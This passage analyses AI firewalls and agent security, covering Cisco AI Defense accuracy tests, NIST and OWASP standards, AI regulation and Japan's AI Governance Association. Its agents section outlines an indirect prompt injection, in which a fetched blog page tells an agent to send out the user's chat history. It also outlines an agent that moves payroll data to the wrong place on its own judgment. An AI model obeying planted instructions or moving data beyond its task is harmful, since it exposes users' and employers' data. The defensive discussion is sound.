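Cisco sells the firewall as the runtime part of AI Defense. Misawa (三澤, 2026) explains in *Security for AI / AI Agent Defense Claw*, a Japanese presentation for Cisco, that the other parts find the AI systems a company is running and test them. The firewall looks for attacks, harmful content and private data, including Japan's national identity numbers. Customers can also add their own rules, which could, for example, let a medical chatbot discuss symptoms in general terms but never give a diagnosis.

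This is a much broader job than blocking questions about weapons, and covering more risks makes a firewall less accurate. If a firewall ran 100 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and their errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

The best outside test is in *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), written for the AI engineering company ML6. Sendín and his colleagues ran about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful, through four products at or near their default settings. The last column of the table applies the rates they measured to the invented traffic above, in which 0.1% of prompts are hostile.

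| Product | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.5% |

Cisco had the best balance, catching almost as many harmful prompts as Google with far fewer false positives. But it still missed about one harmful prompt in six and flagged one harmless prompt in eleven, which would make it hard to use at those settings. On the invented traffic, it would raise nearly 89,000 false alarms. Sendín's biography mentions past collaboration with Cisco, so the test isn't entirely independent.

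ML6 deliberately included ambiguous prompts, and everyday traffic may well be easier. As examples of the difficulty, Sendín notes that the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how", can set off an English filter for offensive language, and that a customer who has just had an accident may swear while making a valid claim.

In its own tests across nine languages, Cisco found false-positive rates of 2.3% to 5.8%. It used its own definitions to label the correct answers, which probably improved the results. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that is wrongly flagged, so the number of attacks doesn't affect it. Cisco is therefore mistaken when it argues that the rate would be much lower in real use because real traffic contains far fewer attacks than the test conversations, about 14% of which were hostile. The rate would fall only if real customers wrote prompts that were easier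 to judge than those in the test, and Cisco itself describes the source conversations as realistic.

Speed seems to be less of a problem. Cisco reports that 90% of checks take no more than 40 milliseconds and 99% no more than 250.

### Agents

Asked in 2024 how AI security would change over the next five to ten years, Oshiba said that attackers would turn to the growing number of connected systems, especially agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as planning a trip and booking the flights. Because he was selling AI security, he was always likely to predict more attacks, but he was right about the targets, and attackers turned to them in less than two years.

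Cisco's *Security for the agentic era* points out that a manipulated agent can take harmful actions, not just say harmful things as a chatbot can. Misawa explains why a filter on the conversation doesn't protect against this. A user might ask an agent to summarise a blog, and the filter rightly lets this harmless request through. The agent then fetches the page, where an attacker has planted instructions to send the user's chat history elsewhere. A filter that checks only the user's prompt can't detect these instructions because they were never in it.

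Cisco therefore also inspects what passes between an agent and its tools. This closes the gap in Misawa's example, but it still only checks text. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), AI firewalls usually miss fully developed attacks on agents. The most effective attacks resemble the tricks con artists play on people, and detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

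Some failures involve no attack or hostile text. In another of Misawa's examples, an agent with permission to read confidential payroll data concludes that it needs its own company's salary levels for a comparison with competitors, and moves the data to the wrong place.

Cisco responds by controlling agents' actions as well as text. It gives every agent an identity and ties it to a responsible person. It blocks all use of tools by default, and the company using the agent then allows specific actions, so an agent might be able to deploy software but not merge changes into the code. In March 2026 Cisco also released DefenseClaw, free software that scans an agent's add-ons before they run, inspects its use of tools and isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. In November, Cisco (2026) and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project that protects running Linux systems while their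 owners install a permanent patch. It protects the machines that agents run on and doesn't filter prompts.

Unlike filters, hard limits still hold after an attack has fooled the model. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds.

A useful agent often needs the same permissions a thief would want. A travel agent has to spend money and send passengers' details to outside companies. OpenAI's safeguard looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. Each confirmation makes the user do some of the work the agent was supposed to save. David C advises limiting what the system can do, and considering whether an LLM is the right tool if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

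## Managing AI risk in companies: standards, regulation and Japan

Tests and filters reduce a company's risk only if somebody decides what to test, reads the results and has the authority to keep a bad model out of use. In late 2023 the two founders of Robust Intelligence proposed different schemes for organising this work.

### How Oshiba and Singer sorted the risks

Oshiba spoke in September 2023 to the Silicon Valley Japan Platform (SVJP), a business network. According to SVJP's *Constraining AI Risks*, the talk covered faults in AI models, such as confident false statements, and people using AI to do harm, for example by making deepfake images. Oshiba's procedure was to detect an anomaly, find its cause and work out how to fix it.

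In a keynote in Tokyo that December, Singer divided the risks into operational, ethical and security risks. A loan model poses an operational risk if it misgrades applicants because a column is in the wrong currency, an ethical risk if it gives women worse grades than men with the same finances, and a security risk if applicants can trick it. According to Robust Intelligence, Singer recommended writing a policy for controlling the risks, automating the testing, installing an AI firewall, and automating the reporting of the findings.

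The company was already using Singer's three categories in March 2023, when it told a University of Tokyo meeting that businesses that deal with all three will govern AI successfully (Institute for Future Initiatives' *Report on Networking Event for Sharing AI Governance Practices and Challenges*). This is too optimistic, because a business can deal with all three in every model it knows about while its staff paste customer data into a chatbot that nobody approved.

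Oshiba's category of harmful use includes harms that a company can't prevent by testing its own models. A bank can stop its own chatbot from writing scam emails, but testing the chatbot won't stop a criminal from cloning a customer's voice with someone else's model and phoning the bank. Singer's categories mostly describe models the company runs itself, the kind Robust Intelligence could sell tests for.

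The other difference is that Singer left out finding the cause. Someone can often trace a loan model's error to the wrong column, but the cause of an LLM's error is often impossible to find, and Cisco still can't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Singer's version is more realistic for LLMs because a firewall can block a bad answer without anyone knowing what caused it. But some causes are easy to find, such as an old price list among the documents a chatbot reads, and a company that never looks for them will keep filtering errors it could have removed.

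### A bank's chatbot and the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more complete scheme, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023. It is voluntary, but some American companies refer to it in purchasing requirements and contracts, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts and fees.

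To govern, the bank names an executive who is responsible for the chatbot and decides who can approve its launch and who can switch it off. Air Canada's case, which Murakami recounts in *AIのリスクと安全性*, shows why this matters. The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own mistake, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The bank continues to govern throughout the other three functions.

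To map, the bank works out what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. It might let the chatbot explain fees but not recommend investments. It would also list the systems the chatbot can reach, since a chatbot that can look up balances could reveal a customer's balance to the wrong person.

To measure, the bank tests for the problems it has mapped. If it asks 2,000 questions about fees and gets 30 wrong answers, the error rate is 1.5%. At that rate, customers who ask 40,000 such questions a month will get about 600 wrong answers.

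To manage the risk, the bank decides what to do about those 600 answers. It could delay the launch, make the chatbot quote the official fee table word for word, or pass fee questions to staff. After the launch, it has to watch for new problems, compensate customers who were misled, and withdraw the chatbot if necessary.

Robust Intelligence's products mainly helped with measuring. The firewall also helps with managing, and Cisco's tools for finding the AI systems in use help with mapping. But software can't decide whether 600 wrong answers a month are acceptable, and the manager of the chatbot project shouldn't decide alone, because they probably want to launch. The *Chief AI Officerガイド* from AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, likewise warns that separate departments can't control these risks on their own.

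### The company's part in writing standards

Oshiba told Help Net Security in 2024 that guidelines from standards bodies were taking the place of missing laws. He named NIST, MITRE, OWASP and the American and British AI safety institutes, and said Robust Intelligence had helped develop these standards.

Oprea and Vassilev (2023) wrote NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI models, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence joined them as authors of the finished edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The biggest change, according to Robust Intelligence (2024), was a new section on generative AI. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: to make a model unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs, to extract private information, or to use it to produce harmful material.

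The timing suggests that Fordyce and Anderson helped write the new section, though the author list doesn't show who wrote what. Both were at Cisco by the next edition, which they wrote with the original two authors and one person from each of the two safety institutes (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Cisco says that edition expands the generative AI section and includes an index that lets other documents refer to each attack. The taxonomy gives people a shared vocabulary, but it is only loosely a standard because a company can't pass or fail it.

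In March 2023, Robust Intelligence created the AI Risk Database, a free tool that records weaknesses in publicly available models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, helped the company improve it, released an open-source version and planned to host it alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI (MITRE, 2023). A laboratory at Indiana University was adding a scanner for the code behind the models. Robust Intelligence had given money to the laboratory, according to the university's Kelley School of Business.

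There is less evidence for the claim about OWASP, a community of software-security specialists that publishes a list of the ten worst risks in LLM applications. According to OWASP (2023), nearly 500 experts proposed 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten, so Robust Intelligence, if it took part, was one of many contributors.

The NIST work created a conflict of interest. Robust Intelligence's summary of the taxonomy lists "a real-time prompt injection detection solution" among the defences against prompt injection, and the company was selling one. In 2023, OWASP recommended defending against the same attack by limiting what the model can access, asking a person to approve sensitive actions and keeping outside text separate from the user's prompt. It did not recommend buying an automatic detector.

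That contrast doesn't show that the company slanted the taxonomy. Detectors do stop some attacks, so an author with nothing to sell could well have listed them too. Two of the four authors didn't work for the company, and when NIST announced the taxonomy it warned that developers have "no foolproof defense", which doesn't help a company sell defenses. The company's staff also had useful knowledge from years of attacking other companies' models, and NIST would have lost many of the people with that experience if it had excluded everyone with a commercial interest. Vendor involvement is normal in this field, and four more security companies began sponsoring OWASP's AI project in September 2026 (OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026)).

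### What happened to the laws

In 2024, Oshiba thought the laws did not yet cover the risks comprehensively. He considered President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI one of the more effective attempts because its safety and security requirements were specific, though he noted it was limited to the federal government. He also thought it "very possible" that Congress would soon vote on AI bills.

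President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by August 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to One Asia Lawyers. Oshiba had also mentioned Colorado's AI law. Before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that is mostly about disclosure and starts in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy.

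The EU AI Act, which Oshiba named as the main law already passed, is only partly in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has required chatbots to make clear to users that they are AI, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in July the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules would require high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, to withstand adversarial examples, and are the part of the Act closest to Oshiba's undergraduate research.

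California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, has been in force since January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to One Asia Lawyers. It requires transparency from the companies that develop these models, but a bank that buys one still has to test its own chatbot.

Oshiba was too hopeful about the US federal government, but his point about standards has held up well. Executive orders and deadlines have changed repeatedly since he spoke, while the NIST framework is still in use, partly because customers can require it in contracts without waiting for Congress.

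### The Tokyo summit and the AI Governance Association

Singer gave his keynote at Robust Intelligence's first AI Risk Management Summit. Executives from 46 organisations attended, including Mizuho, Rakuten and SoftBank. Masaaki Taira, who led the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI, gave the opening remarks and Oshiba gave the closing ones. During a panel, the organisers announced the AI Governance Association (AIGA), a group in which companies would share practices and make proposals to policymakers. Over 25 companies had already joined, and Robust Intelligence was to run its administration.

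AIGA had 126 full members by November 2025 (Sakuma, *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営‧実務の現状と課題*, 2025). It is now an incorporated association, and Oshiba is one of its three representative directors. In June 2026 the association partnered with GARP, an international association of risk managers, to bring Japanese AI oversight closer to global standards (Jp¥online, *Japan's AI Governance Association Partners With GARP to Align AI Oversight*, 2026).

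Voluntary guidance matters more in Japan than in Europe because Japan's AI law requires so little. The law, fully in force since September 2025, has 28 articles and no penalties. Only one article is really addressed to companies, and it requires them to try to use AI actively and to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harm and give companies advice, and press reports suggest it may publicly name some of them. Most of the practical detail is in non-binding guidelines. AIGA turns guidelines like these into a 36-item checklist that its members use to grade themselves.

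Thirty-seven companies completed it in September 2025. Most had written rules, named someone responsible and trained their staff. The companies did worse on technical defences against attacks and misuse, on checks by outsiders, and on managing risks continuously. One said it assessed risks only before a system went into use. All 37 were using generative AI, and nine let some of its output reach people outside the company without a human check.

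These companies apparently found governing easier than measuring, perhaps because they could adapt committees and rules they already had. The result supports Oshiba's case for continuous testing, but it also serves the interests of companies that sell testing, and fewer than a third of the members took part. Still, companies have little reason to rate themselves poorly, so the weaknesses they reported are probably real.

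AIGA has also proposed a formula for deciding whether an AI project is worth its risk:

risk-adjusted return = (after-tax operating profit − expected loss) / (capital invested + cost of extra controls),

where the expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose the bank invests $4 million in its chatbot and gains $600,000 a year after tax, a return of 15%. A 10% yearly chance of losing $5 million takes $500,000 off the profit and reduces the return to 2.5%. If the bank spends $500,000 on controls that lower the chance to 2%, the return recovers to 11.1% ($500,000 / $4.5 million).

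Sakuma notes that the formula counts all spending on controls as a one-off investment, which may overstate the return somewhat. For a subscription, the error can be much larger. If the controls cost the bank $500,000 after tax every year, they use up the rest of the profit and the return is zero, which is worse than having no controls. The probabilities are also mostly guesswork, and a seller of controls benefits when the customer's guess is high.

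### A seller among the advisers

The conflict of interest is more serious in AIGA than in the NIST taxonomy. Hiroaki Sakuma, who runs AIGA's secretariat, worked at the economy ministry and later at Robust Intelligence. He now sits on the AI governance panel of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員*, 2026), and in November 2025 he was a policy adviser to the Cabinet Secretariat (Sakuma, 2025, in *データ活⽤の基盤となるデータ‧AIガバナンスについて*). Oshiba's fellow representative directors are Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University professor who advises the government and consults for companies, and an executive of the insurer Tokio Marine, which SVJP lists among Robust Intelligence's customers.

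AIGA wants boards of directors to treat AI governance as one of their duties and to be judged on it by objective criteria. Both proposals are reasonable, and they would probably also increase sales of testing software.

Yasukazu Hirata's work shows how easily the two roles can mix. He set up Robust Intelligence's Japanese business in 2022, works for Cisco and heads the AIGA working group on what members should aim to do. His Cisco presentation *AIガバナンス、倫理、セキュリティ* (Hirata, 2025) reduces AI governance to three steps: discover the AI in use, detect its risks and protect it. He says a commercial product is essential for this, then presents Cisco AI Defense, which covers all three steps. Singer's first step in 2023 was to write a policy, which a company can do without buying anything. Hirata mentions policies only as access settings. A product is not essential for every company, since a small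 firm with one chatbot could start with a written policy and a few hundred test questions in a spreadsheet.

The case for letting such people advise is that Japan had few others with the experience. At the University of Tokyo meeting in 2023, participants said that Japanese companies often didn't know where to start, and Robust Intelligence had at least tested models for paying customers. AIGA has also brought in people who don't sell testing tools, including a lawyer from Mori Hamada & Matsumoto who in 2024 joined the expert council of the working group on members' aims. The ministry's panel includes Google and Amazon, so Sakuma is one of several advisers with business ties, and it also includes a consumer organisation.

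Oshiba's public role in Japan now extends beyond risk management. He was one of four speakers in *AI共創時代の生存戦略*, a panel on how Japan can stay independent of both American and Chinese AI, which the business school GLOBIS published in January 2026. AIGA shares this concern about dependence and counts reliance on foreign LLM suppliers among the business risks that Japanese boards should weigh.
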